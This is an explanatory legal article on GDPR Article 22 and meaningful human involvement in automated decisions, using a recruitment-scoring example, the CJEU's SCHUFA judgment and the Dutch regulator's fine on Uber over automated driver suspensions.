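# Human influence over automated decisions under the GDPR

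## What the GDPR says about machine and human decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. It has applied to companies and public bodies since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that a computer makes without human involvement, such as automatically refusing a loan. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is the controller, and the person whose data it processes is the data subject.

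In a hypothetical case, an employer receives 1,200 applications for ten customer service jobs. Software scores each application from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting every one that scores below 60. One applicant scores 54. Her file appears on a recruiter's screen with "reject" already filled in, the recruiter clicks "approve", and the applicant gets a refusal by e-mail the same afternoon. The employer has a log entry with the recruiter's name to prove that a human took the last step, but the recruiter may never have read the application. It is therefore unclear whether the recruiter or the software rejected her, and Article 22 protects her only if the software did.

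### The four paragraphs of Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a data subject "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for that person or "similarly significantly affects" him or her. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions that must all be met for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

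The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU reads the word broadly enough that it can cover a credit score which one company calculates and another relies on heavily.

Legal effects are changes to someone's rights or legal status. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) give the examples of cancelling a contract, denying a housing benefit and refusing someone admission to a country. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection regulators, wrote the guidelines, which lawyers usually cite as WP251. They say that an effect must be close in significance to a legal effect to count as "similarly" significant. Decisions that deny someone a job opportunity, credit or a university place could meet this threshold. A fashion shop's advertisement aimed at women of a certain age in Brussels usually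 would not, but repeatedly showing advertisements for high-interest loans to a person in financial difficulty might.

The rejected applicant's case clearly meets two of the conditions, because a refusal is a decision and she loses the chance of a job. Only whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing is in doubt.

Under the three exceptions in Article 22(2), a controller may leave the decision to a machine if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. An employer would probably try the contract exception. In the Working Party's example, a business that receives tens of thousands of applications may find it practically impossible to identify suitable candidates without an automatic sift, so automated shortlisting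 may be necessary. The exception is not available if an effective and less intrusive method exists, so an employer with 1,200 applications would find it harder to show necessity than one with 40,000. Consent is not obviously easier to rely on. Article 7(4) makes it relevant whether a contract depends on consent to processing that the contract does not need, and an applicant who must consent or give up on the job has little freedom to refuse. For authorisation by law, Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion.

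When the controller relies on the exceptions for contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to give the data subject at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on the exception for decisions authorised by law, that law must contain safeguards, and the CJEU held that they must include at least the same rights.

Article 22(4) adds a limit for special categories of data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used for identification, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may be based on such data only if the data subject has explicitly consented to their use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The controller must also have suitable safeguards in place. Even if an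 automated hiring decision were necessary for a contract, the employer would therefore still need explicit consent or such a law, along with safeguards, before its software could take account of an illness mentioned in a CV.

Recital 71 is part of the GDPR's preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles but which does not create duties by itself. The recital gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as a typical example of the decisions Article 22 covers, so hiring is clearly within the article's scope. It also lists a right to an explanation of the decision among the safeguards, which Article 22(3) does not mention, and states that such a measure "should not concern a child". The Working Party did not treat that statement as an absolute ban, because it does not appear in Article 22 itself, but advised controllers generally not to rely on the article's exceptions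 when making decisions about children.

Four other articles complete the picture:

- Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data that evaluates aspects of a person, for instance performance at work, and the score of 54 is a product of it.
- Article 13 obliges a controller that collects data from the data subject to disclose any solely automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the consequences to expect.
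- Article 14 imposes the same duty on a controller that obtained the data from somebody else.
- Article 15 lets the data subject ask for this information.

Profiling and automated decisions overlap, but each can occur without the other. The Working Party gives the example of a speeding fine that follows directly from a camera's evidence, which is an automated decision that need not involve profiling. A recruiter who reads an application and also considers a profiling score is using profiling to help make a human decision.

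### Where the rule comes from

The idea is almost forty years older than the GDPR. Article 2 of the French data protection act of 6 January 1978 barred courts from using automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality as a basis for any decision involving an assessment of human behaviour. For administrative and private decisions, it prohibited such processing only as the *sole* basis, and the word "sole" now causes the difficulty in the applicant's case.

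The EU took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, whereas a regulation such as the GDPR applies directly. Article 15 required member states to give every person the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to him", such as creditworthiness or performance at work (text reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service). In *Minding the machine*, an early analysis of the provision, Bygrave (2000) called it a qualified right.

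According to FIDIS, a European research network on identity, the European Commission proposed Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor, because it feared that people would lose their capacity to influence institutions that judged them on their "data shadow" alone. It also feared that human decision-makers might give a computer's result too much weight, because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and abdicate responsibility. Read literally, Article 15 did not address this second fear, because it covered only decisions made without a human. The GDPR has the same gap because it kept the word "solely".

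Article 15 had little practical effect. FIDIS found no case law on it. National versions could also be weak. The law firm Allen & Overy's note *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* points out that the United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 1998 contained no general prohibition and only let people object by written notice.

Article 22 goes further than the directive. The directive's exception for contracts did not require that automation be necessary, and it required no safeguards when data subjects got the contract they had asked for. The GDPR's contract exception always requires both. Article 22 also places a special limit on the use of sensitive data. But it adds an exception for explicit consent, and it puts the word "similarly" before "significantly affects", which the Working Party reads as tying the threshold to that of a legal effect. *The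 Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (Mendoza and Bygrave, 2017) concludes that Article 22 is on its face the stronger protection, but doubts that it will have much practical effect on automated profiling.

### A prohibition or a right to invoke

For some years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22(1) is a prohibition. The law firm Bird & Bird noted in a guide to the GDPR that it could be read as one, but left room for a more lenient reading, on which the data subject has a right to object and the controller may carry out the processing until she does.

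Whether Article 22(1) is a right to invoke or a prohibition makes a large difference in practice. Suppose the software rejected an applicant and the recruiter's click had no influence on the decision. The applicant believes that somebody read her application, so she has no reason to object. If Article 22(1) is only a right that she must invoke, the employer faces no consequences under it as long as she does not find out. If it is a prohibition, the employer broke the law when it sent the rejection e-mail, unless one of the exceptions applied.

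The Working Party read Article 22(1) as a prohibition, although the text at first seems to support the lenient reading. Article 22(1) uses the word "right", it is in a chapter on the rights of the data subject, and Article 12(2) refers to the exercise of rights "under Articles 15 to 22". The Working Party answered that the position of Article 22 is weak evidence, because the same chapter contains Articles 13 and 14, which impose duties that the controller must perform without any request. It argued that Article 12(2) makes sense on either reading, because Article 22(3) contains rights that a person does exercise, such as the right to human intervention. It also pointed out that Article 21, which does create a right to object, requires the controller to bring that right explicitly to the data subject's attention, while Article 22 contains no such requirement.

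Two further arguments against reading Article 22(1) as a right to object concern its exceptions. The Working Party thought it contradictory that a person could both object to processing and explicitly consent to it. This is perhaps the weaker argument, since a rule could treat consent as giving up the right to object. The second argument is stronger. If Article 22(1) were a right to object, a successful objection would lead to human intervention. But the contract and consent exceptions apply only where the data subject can obtain human intervention anyway. A person who objected would therefore get it whether or not one of these exceptions applied, so the two exceptions would have no function. Recital 71 supports the same conclusion, because it states when solely automated decision-making "should be allowed", which would be strange if it were generally permitted.

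The CJEU agreed with the regulators in December 2023, when it had what Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) described as its first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The Court held that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle" and that the individual does not need to invoke its infringement. It gave the point only a short paragraph and did not go through the textual arguments, but its position is clear. The employer must therefore check whether a decision is solely automated before using the software, not wait for a complaint.

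### What counts as a human taking part

A decision can be "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a person handles the file. Otherwise, an employer could avoid the provision by paying someone to click a button. The Working Party says that a controller cannot avoid it "by fabricating human involvement". If a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

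The guidelines say a controller must show that the oversight is meaningful and more than "a token gesture". The person who carries it out should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the Working Party's example of a process that meets this standard, software produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a human reviews it and takes account of other factors before making the final decision. The other factors matter because someone who looks only at the recommendation has no other information to weigh against it.

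To apply this test, one would need to know whether the recruiter could have changed "reject" to "invite", whether she was able to judge an application for this kind of work, and whether she looked at the application or just at the number 54. Her click and the log entry are not enough on their own. A recruiter who reads the whole file, considers it properly and reaches the same result as the software has still made a human decision.

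The guidelines are the regulators' interpretation, and a court may depart from them. The CJEU did not confirm or reject this part of them in its 2023 judgment, because it was dealing with an automated score and treated the "solely" condition as met without examining what a human reviewer would have to do. The Working Party also did not specify how much time a review takes, what share of recommendations a reviewer might be expected to reject, or when following the machine becomes "routine".

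The test can be divided into formal and substantive influence. *Formal influence* is the human's recognised power to change the outcome. It consists of authority, a mandate to use it, and a place in the process before the decision takes effect. *Substantive influence* is the human's actual ability to reach a different outcome for good reasons, which requires information, time, competence and independence from the machine's output. Job descriptions, procedures and software settings are usually enough to check formal influence, but assessing substantive influence requires looking at how people work.

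This division into formal and substantive follows the regulators' criteria fairly closely, although they do not use these two terms. In WP251, authority is a formal criterion and considering all relevant data is a substantive one. "Competence" is ambiguous because in legal English it can mean either a power or a skill. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), removes the ambiguity by using "competence" for the assigned authority to alter the outcome and treating training separately. It then covers independence, diligence and means. The means include information, resources and time. They also include a procedure that lets the reviewer step in before the decision reaches the individual, which is a formal criterion.

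Each kind of influence can exist without the other. A recruiter who has full authority but must clear 1,200 files by evening has little more than formal influence, and if she approves whatever the software recommends, the result is *nominal review*. An assistant may read every application carefully and judge each one well, but the decision is still not a human one if the assistant cannot change the recommendation and no manager has to listen. Both kinds are necessary, and it makes sense to check formal influence first because, if it is missing, there is no need to check the other.

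### Before the decision and after it

The human role described so far comes before the decision. Article 22 also gives a human a role after it. Recital 71 and many regulators use "intervention" for both, which is confusing. It is clearer to use *human involvement* when a person takes part before the decision takes effect, and *human intervention* for the review that a data subject may demand afterwards under Article 22(3).

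The Working Party describes the person who reviews a decision afterwards in almost the same terms as the person involved before it is made. Both need the authority and capability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data. But the later reviewer must also take account of anything the data subject has added, whereas a recruiter who works before the decision may have no contact with the applicant. The later review also happens only on request, so an applicant who does not know that she may ask for it, or who has already taken another job, will not get one.

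Article 22 does not apply if a human is meaningfully involved before the decision. Human intervention after the decision is a safeguard for decisions that Article 22 covers but permits under an exception. The safeguard does not replace the exception, so an employer cannot make an unlawful automated rejection lawful by offering a review later.

This makes the word "solely" a sharp threshold. Suppose two job applicants each score 54. The software alone rejects the first, and the employer relies on contractual necessity. She has a right to meaningful information about the logic, to a human review, to state her view and to contest the result. A recruiter reads the second applicant's application for ten minutes, weighs the score against it and rejects her. She has none of those rights under Article 22, and the limit in Article 22(4) does not protect her either. The Working Party's non-binding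 advice is that giving her the information about the logic is still good practice.

The GDPR's general rules still protect her. The employer needs a lawful basis for the processing, must keep the data accurate and must give her access to them. If it relies on its own legitimate interests, she may object under Article 21. The employer may also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which is a documented analysis of risks. The Working Party reads Article 35(3)(a) as requiring one for significant decisions based on systematic and extensive profiling, even when they are not wholly automated.

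This arrangement has some logic, since an applicant whose file a competent person has already judged has less need of a second person. But it also gives the employer a reason to put a human in the process and overstate what that human does. The Working Party itself suggests this route to controllers that have no exception, provided they "significantly" increase the level of human intervention. If the employer adds only the recruiter's click, the applicant is still entitled to everything in Article 22, but she will not learn this from the refusal e-mail. The employer must show that the recruiter's part was real, because Article 5(2) requires it to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's principles. The Working Party therefore expects the impact assessment to record how far humans take part in the decision and at what stage.

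## Finding which step determines the outcome

The applicant who scored 54 went through a short process, with one score, one recruiter and one click. In a longer process, some applicants may get a human decision while others get none, and several steps may each appear to be the decisive one. Anyone judging whether a human had real influence must first find out which step determined the outcome.

Suppose the same employer recruits nationwide a year later and receives 10,000 applications. These figures are also invented. The software again scores each application from 0 to 100. It e-mails a refusal to the 7,000 applicants who score below 50, and no recruiter sees their files. It labels the other 3,000 applications "invite" or "reject" and shows them to the recruiters, who reject 2,500 and invite 500 to an interview.

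The employer rejects 9,500 people, 7,000 of them (74%) without any human involvement. But a recruiter chooses each of the 500 people who get an interview, so the employer can truthfully say that a human makes every final selection.

### Mapping the process

A practical way to find the step is to take one person, list everything that happened between her application and the answer, and note after each step which answers were still possible. The step that left only one possible answer fixed the result. For the 10,000 applicants the list is short:

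| Step | Who acts | Applicants who can still get an interview afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the criteria and the cut-off of 50 | Managers | Everyone who applies |
| Scoring, and refusing everyone below 50 | Software | 3,000 |
| Labelling the rest "invite" or "reject" | Software | 3,000 |
| Deciding on each labelled application | Recruiters | 500 |

An applicant with 49 points lost her chance at the second step, while one with 54 still had a chance, at least formally, when her file reached a recruiter. The list shows what people later in the process are allowed to do, but they may rarely do it. If recruiters follow the label in almost every case, the label determines the outcome in practice, regardless of the employer's procedures. Finding such a step requires records of how the cases ended.

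The employer might object that humans did decide about the 7,000, because its managers chose the criteria and the cut-off. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, considered a similar point when it examined how employers use recruitment software. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, configuring a scoring tool is not enough to count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a real person and cannot directly alter a specific outcome. The UK now has its own version of the GDPR, so this view does not bind anyone in the EU. But the same reasoning applies there, because a manager who sets a cut-off knows nothing about the people who will later fall below it.

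The ICO treats yes-or-no requirements differently. Its *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* gives the example of recruitment software that rejects everyone who lacks a required qualification or the right to work in the UK. The ICO does not count this as automated decision-making, because the software only carries out what a human decided in advance. This exception may not hold in the EU, because the Working Party counted the camera-based speeding fine as an automated decision even though the speed limit was also set in advance.

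### What each arrangement leaves to the human

Most of the employers that the ICO examined believed that their software recommended and a human decided. The 3,000 labelled applications follow this arrangement, in which the human, on paper, controls the whole outcome and the software supplies a starting point. In the ICO's example of a process that does work this way, a recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, with the CVs to hand, before deciding about each candidate. A diagram of the process would not show whether the recruiter did this or simply approved the software's recommendations.

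When a machine sorts cases, it influences which ones a human examines, or how closely. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers examined those rated riskier more closely. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) recounts that the Home Office defended the tool by saying it only allocated applications and did not decide them. Officers did make the decisions, but applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were more likely to be refused.

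Sorting can also mean that no human ever looks at a file. The campaign group Privacy International (2026) tested recruitment software whose "Screening Rules" feature lets an employer choose which scores send a candidate to a "Reject" folder. A manager could open that folder, but the ICO often saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at low scorers. In its case study, a manager who had been trained to review every score focused on the candidates marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO classed the red rejections as solely automated. It took the same view of a process in which managers interview the top of a ranked list and make a real choice among those candidates, but reject everyone else by hand without considering each application.

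One organisation can also calculate a score that another uses to decide whether to grant a loan or benefit. The second organisation may know the score but not how it was calculated. A person there can weigh the score against other facts but cannot check the calculation.

Human and machine may instead assess the same case in parallel, without seeing each other's result. The human's influence then depends on how the two results are combined. If an invitation needs both approvals, the machine can block any applicant, and if one approval is enough, the human can invite anyone. The machine's influence is harder to see when the results are averaged. Suppose the employer gives the software's score a weight of 70% and the recruiter's 30%, both out of 100, and invites everyone whose combined score is at least 60. The recruiter can contribute at most 30 points, so an applicant whose software score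 is below about 43 is rejected even if the recruiter gives her the full 100. Above about 86, the software's part alone reaches 60, and she is invited whatever the recruiter's score. The recruiter's judgment matters only between those two values, so if most applicants score below 43, it matters for only a minority.

In the last arrangement, the machine decides ordinary cases and a human handles the exceptions. Palmiotto describes the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa. If the automated checks produce no hit, the system issues the authorisation. If there is a hit, officials in a member state process the application manually. Norway's immigration directorate likewise automates only approvals in family immigration and citizenship cases. Every refusal therefore involves a human, which is the reverse of what happened to the 7,000 applicants. The automated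 approvals may still fall under Article 22. Palmiotto concludes that the article covers favourable decisions too, because it does not limit legal effects to "adverse" ones, as the EU's parallel rule for law enforcement does.

### Which step is the "decision"

Article 22 applies to a "decision", which many commentators took to mean the final decision in the process. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argued that nothing in the text requires this. Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", and a recommendation that leads to a particular result for someone could be such a measure. They also quote an older, opposing definition from Bygrave, who treats a decision as a stance towards a person, distinct from the stages that prepare or support it. Davis and Schwemer raise an objection to their own reading too. If a recommendation is already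 a decision, the word "solely" seems to lose its purpose, because a careful human judgment at the end would no longer take the process outside Article 22.

The problem of "locating decisions" comes from Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), which examined what they call multi-stage profiling, where some stages are automated and others may be manual. One of the five complications they raised is that a process may have adequate human input overall but none for a subset of people. In the recruitment example, human input in 3,000 files does nothing for the other 7,000. Article 22 gives its right to each data subject, so it makes sense to examine each group separately. The ICO reached the same conclusion under UK law when it insisted on meaningful human involvement for every candidate.

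It can also be unclear which step was the decision. This makes little practical difference for the applicant with 49 points, because no human took part in the score, the cut-off or the e-mail. It is crucial for the applicant with 54, because the decision was solely automated if it was the label, but may not have been if it was the recruiter's click.

Binns and Veale also asked whether an effect must occur to be significant, or whether a potential effect is enough. The cut-off could have denied all 10,000 applicants an interview but denied only 7,000. If the effect must occur, the other 3,000 were not subject to a significant automated decision at that step. This reading helps the employer little with the notice that Article 13 requires, because when it collects the data it does not yet know who will fall below 50.

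The remaining two complications are that early automation can rule out later outcomes despite human input, and that attention to the final step can distract from the importance of earlier ones. However carefully the recruiters read, they cannot invite any of the 7,000. The employer's claim about "every final selection" is accurate because it refers only to the last stage. Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought the focus on the final step was perhaps the most significant of the five problems. In the recruitment example, the uneven spread of human input seems at least as serious, because it alone accounts for 74% of the rejections.

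Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could interpret the GDPR clearly, fairly and consistently in many realistic cases. Two years later, the EU's highest court had to interpret it in such a case.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that informs banks and other businesses about consumers' creditworthiness. It calculates a score for how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. To do so, it assigns her to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as they did.

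A woman identified in the judgment as OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods, but it withheld the factors behind the score and their weighting as trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions. OQ complained in October 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

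The Wiesbaden court doubted that SCHUFA's role was as modest as the company claimed, because the score normally determined whether and how a business would contract with someone. It asked the CJEU whether calculating the score is itself a solely automated decision when the agency sends the score to another controller that "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. The CJEU would need to answer a second question, on whether Germany could make its own rules for the use of scores, only if it answered no to the first.

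On 7 December 2023 the CJEU answered yes to the first question, holding that the result of the credit calculation was itself a decision. The calculation was automated profiling, so the Court treated the "solely" condition as met. It considered the effect significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is insufficient. The Court did not need to answer the second question.

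Once the Court treated the score itself as the decision, the requirement that it be based "solely" on automated processing was easily met, because nobody at SCHUFA assesses each consumer by hand. The bank employee's role therefore mattered only to the condition about effects, where the Court considered how heavily the bank relied on the score.

The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, even though its calculation largely determined that decision. OQ would also have no way to obtain information about the logic involved. SCHUFA would not owe it to her because it would not be making an automated decision, and the bank might owe it to her but would generally be unable to provide it.

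As a result, SCHUFA may calculate such scores only under one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible legal basis, Paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, and had serious doubts about it because it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that assessment to the Wiesbaden court, but noted that SCHUFA would automatically breach the prohibition without a valid legal basis. It added that a national law allowing such decisions must also comply with the GDPR's general principles and its rules on lawful processing.

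### How strong is "strongly"

The judgment sets no threshold for when a score determines the outcome. The Court wrote that the bank "draws strongly" on the score, that the score plays "a determining role", and that a low score leads to refusal in almost all cases. It did not test these facts, because it took them from the Wiesbaden court, as the commentary on Verfassungsblog also noted. The facts cover only low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score but still examine high scorers closely. The score would then determine the outcome for low scorers but only inform it for high scorers.

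Commentators disagree about what a human at the bank could do to change the result. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a paper on human oversight under the EU's newer AI law, takes the strict view that the test is whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, "even if the responsible person has formal and substantive decision-making powers". Palmiotto reads the judgment as a call to examine both the machine's role and the discretion left to the human. She thinks the case was clear-cut because the evidence showed that the bank had no real discretion, and that "determining role" will be harder to apply elsewhere.

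Palmiotto's reading fits the facts better, because the Court never described an employee who had real power and used it. But the strict reading follows the wording of the ruling, which refers to reliance but not to powers. The two readings lead to different results if a recruiter studies every file properly and still agrees with the label 97 times out of 100. Under the strict reading, the label might count as the decision, while Palmiotto's reading would allow the conclusion that the recruiter decided and the software was usually right.

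It is also unclear whether the ruling applies within a single organisation. The question put to the Court concerned a controller that sends a score to "a third-party controller", and the Court stressed that three parties were involved. Part of its reasoning does not fit an employer that runs its own scoring software, because that employer makes the decision and can also find out how the score was produced, so the applicant knows whom to ask. The rest of the reasoning, about evading Article 22 by calling a score mere preparation, fits fairly well. It would be strange if an employer could avoid the ruling by calculating the score itself.

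Renting the software raises a similar problem. A supplier that processes applications only on the employer's instructions is a processor under the GDPR, not a second controller, so the arrangement may legally resemble in-house scoring even though another company runs the computers. This uncertainty affects only the 2,500 applicants whom a recruiter rejected. The 7,000 below the cut-off do not need the SCHUFA judgment to come within Article 22, because the employer's own system refused them without human involvement.

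### Cases since SCHUFA

The CJEU's next judgment on credit scoring was *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C‑203/22, February 2025). Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg GDPR judgments from EU courts in 2025* summarises it as holding that a controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the data subject can understand which of her data it used and how. A controller that invokes trade secrets must give the material to the authority or court, which then balances the competing rights. The judgment makes the finding that a score is a decision more useful, but it does not clarify what "strongly" means.

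In March 2026, SCHUFA reduced the inputs to its score from about 250 data attributes to 12 criteria, and consumers can now recalculate their own scores, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*. The reform does not take the score outside Article 22, because a lender can rely just as heavily on a score that everyone understands.

German courts had to decide how much SCHUFA must reveal. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* ("The principle of ineffectiveness in German SCHUFA case law"), a September commentary, Janal (2026) wrote that CJEU judgments of 2023 and 2025 had strengthened people's rights to information. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was due to rule on four such claims on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that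 the court rejected SCHUFA's general reliance on trade secrecy and required the company to explain how it weighs each type of data. According to the same report, the court also found that six appeal courts had demanded too much proof from consumers, and it sent the four cases back to Dresden. The standard of proof matters to anyone relying on the 2023 judgment, because consumers seldom know how strongly a bank relied on their score.

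A reference from Austria's Supreme Court, C‑568/25 *Universal Versand*, is pending before the CJEU and was lodged on 27 August 2025, according to IPCuria's *All referrals*. The consumer association VKI sued an online shop that automatically refuses some customers payment by instalments or "buy now, pay later" because of a credit rating. The CJEU must decide whether this is automated decision-making under the GDPR, according to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025). The Austrian court also asked whether the shop has to give customers an easy way to challenge the result and explain their situation, as CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU’s top court to clarify rules* reports. Since the shop's refusal is automatic, the answer may clarify which effects are significant more than how far a human may rely on a score.

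### Beyond the automated decision

An earlier Dutch case shows that a court can protect people from an automated assessment without deciding whether it falls under Article 22. Claimants led by the human rights organisation NJCM challenged SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, and argued that submitting a risk report about someone was itself an automated decision. As *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains, the court agreed that the report had a significant effect but gave no opinion on whether it met the GDPR's definition. The court considered that effect when assessing whether the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life.

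Palmiotto recommends a similar change of focus. She examined systems in migration and asylum, using field research by Derya Ozkul, and found that most of them assist officials without replacing them. To solely automated decisions she adds three categories based on what the machine's output is for:

- Automated triage sorts and assigns cases. UK software, for instance, distributed applications for residence after Brexit among caseworkers according to their skills and experience.
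- Automated suspicion marks people for investigation. A Home Office tool that looked for sham marriages sorted couples into red and green, and a high-risk rating could lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days.
- Automated evidence helps to prove a fact. Canadian authorities withdrew refugee status from two sisters mainly because of a photo comparison by facial recognition software.

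Palmiotto's method is to ask whether the outcome is a decision about an individual, what role the human has in relation to that outcome, what role the human has in relation to the machine's output, and which fundamental rights are at stake. The first two questions are enough for the 7,000 applicants, because a refusal is a decision and no human had any role in it. Calling the cut-off "triage" would be a mistake, since in Palmiotto's examples a triaged case still goes to an official, and these applications went to nobody. She also warns that authorities use the term for tools that in fact create suspicion.

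The 3,000 labelled applications are harder to classify. The score could count as evidence of an applicant's suitability, but the label "reject" is a proposed decision rather than a step that assigns a case, starts an investigation or proves a fact. Palmiotto developed her categories for migration and invites specialists in other areas of public law to extend them. Recruitment would probably need a further category for recommendations.

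Palmiotto's approach has a clear advantage where the state makes the decision. In its cases on air passenger and telecommunications data, the CJEU required a human to re-examine every automated hit before the authorities took any measure against the person, without first classifying the systems as fully or partly automated. But several of the rights she relies on, such as access to the file, mainly bind public authorities and are less useful to someone applying for a job with a private company. The 2,500 applicants whom recruiters rejected therefore still depend largely on Article 22. Whether it protects them depends on what the recruiters were allowed to do with the label and what they actually did.

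## Checking that the human has the power to change the outcome

The recruiters who handled the 3,000 labelled applications may still have been unable to change the outcome. An auditor can usually find this out from written procedures, the software's permission settings and a few time stamps, without watching anyone work. The auditor first checks whether a human acts before the decision takes effect, then whether that person may depart from the machine's output without permission or penalty. Even if the software allows this, the organisation's policy may require the person to follow the score. If the decision has already had effects, the auditor also checks whether anyone can undo them.

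### Acting before the decision takes effect

In recruitment, whether a human intervenes in time mostly depends on when the refusal goes out. If the recruiter's click sends the e-mail, she has acted in time. But the software might instead send all refusals at five o'clock and let recruiters change any label before then. A recruiter who opens only 80 of her 200 files has then taken part in at most 80 decisions. The other 120 applicants get the software's decision by default, although she had the power to change every one. The employer can detect this only if its log records when someone opened each file as well as when the e-mail was sent.

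The largest fine so far for leaving humans out of such decisions went to Uber, over drivers who lost access to its app. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the company €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and published on 21 August. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling's Reuters report based on the decision, ranks the fine second under the GDPR, behind the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

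The case began in France, where the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the national data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The AP took over because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint arrived in 2020, but PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers, dates it to 2019 in its press release *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026).

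Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings, and suspended drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud. Sterling gives two of the triggers as apparent detours to inflate the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. CNIL, which worked with the AP throughout the procedure, explains that these suspensions and deactivations were all automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

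PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human being should have looked at these decisions "first". Uber had replied that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. But a driver who disputes a suspension has already lost access to the app, so any later review is human intervention, not human involvement.

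A law firm's note on Mondaq describes the finding differently. According to the note, the AP considered that Uber could have had humans review the decisions, but that such a review must be effective and able to change the outcome, "which was not the case here". This could suggest that Uber had reviewers who lacked that power. CNIL's account is more reliable on this point because CNIL examined the draft decision, and in that account there was no reviewer whose powers would need to be assessed.

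### Why a temporary suspension counted

Uber's fraud suspensions "similarly significantly" affected drivers, according to CNIL, because a driver with a blocked account can no longer take rides or earn money. Uber said that the suspensions were usually brief, so it could argue that their effect was not significant, but the regulators looked at what happened while a suspension lasted.

The Amsterdam District Court had taken the opposite view five years earlier, in a March 2021 case about Uber drivers. It held that a temporary block after a fraud signal had no lasting effect and therefore did not meet the threshold in Article 22. The AP's view seems closer to the Working Party's guidelines, which treat a prolonged or permanent impact as one of several signs of significance. A week without work can matter a good deal to someone who pays rent from daily fares.

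Neither view sets a minimum duration. A ten-minute block while a driver confirms her identity would probably not count, but a block of several weeks probably would. For blocks in between, the effect presumably depends on how much the driver earns through the app and whether she can work elsewhere in the meantime. An employer whose software puts an applicant "on hold" faces the same uncertainty, because a hold that lasts until the interviews are over has the effect of a refusal.

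### Uber's answer and the state of the case

Uber disputes the most serious part of the finding. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and did not permanently deactivate accounts suspected of fraud without human review. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports a weaker reply, that Uber no longer uses automated systems alone to deactivate drivers permanently. That leaves open the possibility that it once did.

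The reports also disagree about the period. Gore-Langton gives 2020 to 2022. Sterling, who worked from the decision, gives 2018 to 2022, as does the AP's own statement, which *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes. The longer period is therefore almost certainly right. The period matters to Uber's defence because, as Paganini points out, the appeal will have to establish whether the human reviews and the appeals process existed at the time or came later. PersonalData.IO maintains that drivers received no warning and had no opportunity to appeal.

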